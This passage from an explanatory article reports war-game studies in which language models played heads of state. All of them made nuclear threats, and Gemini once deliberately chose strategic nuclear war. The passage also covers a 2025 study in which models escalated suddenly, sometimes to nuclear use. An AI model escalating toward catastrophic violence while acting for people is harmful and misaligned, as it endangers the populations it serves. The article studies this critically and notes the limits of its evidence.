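Every model made nuclear threats, but they differed in how far they escalated. Claude's median was around 850, so it usually went well past the tactical threshold, but it never reached 1,000, which is strategic nuclear war. Gemini varied most and was the only model to deliberately choose strategic nuclear war, in one of its 14 appearances. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because random accidents escalated its choices, which were 725 (an expanded nuclear campaign) and 950 (a final nuclear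 warning).

These public models had their usual safety training, but it did not stop them from threatening nuclear war in a game. Ordinary refusals therefore probably do not restrain a model cast as a head of state. The paper attributes the limit on Claude's escalation to learning, since the other two models could escalate further, so training might be able to limit a model's actions as well as its answers.

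Earlier models escalated too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with five models, in which eight AI agents played different countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none calmed the crisis over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual post-training, escalated most. In a separate test, the small Llama 3.1 8B was far more aggressive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 2025 paper's repeat of the eight-country game, two simple changes that a user could make reduced escalation substantially.

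That last result is a reason not to treat any of these games as a forecast. If a few changes to the set-up can make the models less aggressive, the scores partly measure the set-up. The models also chose from a list of actions that included nuclear war, with no real cities at risk, and they may have treated the crisis as fiction. Without human players in the same roles, the games can't show whether officers would have been more careful.

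The sample is also small. Claude avoided strategic nuclear war in all 14 of its games, but a model that chose it 19% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all 14. None of the games tested a government edition, and summarising reports in Maven is a very different task from commanding a nuclear arsenal.
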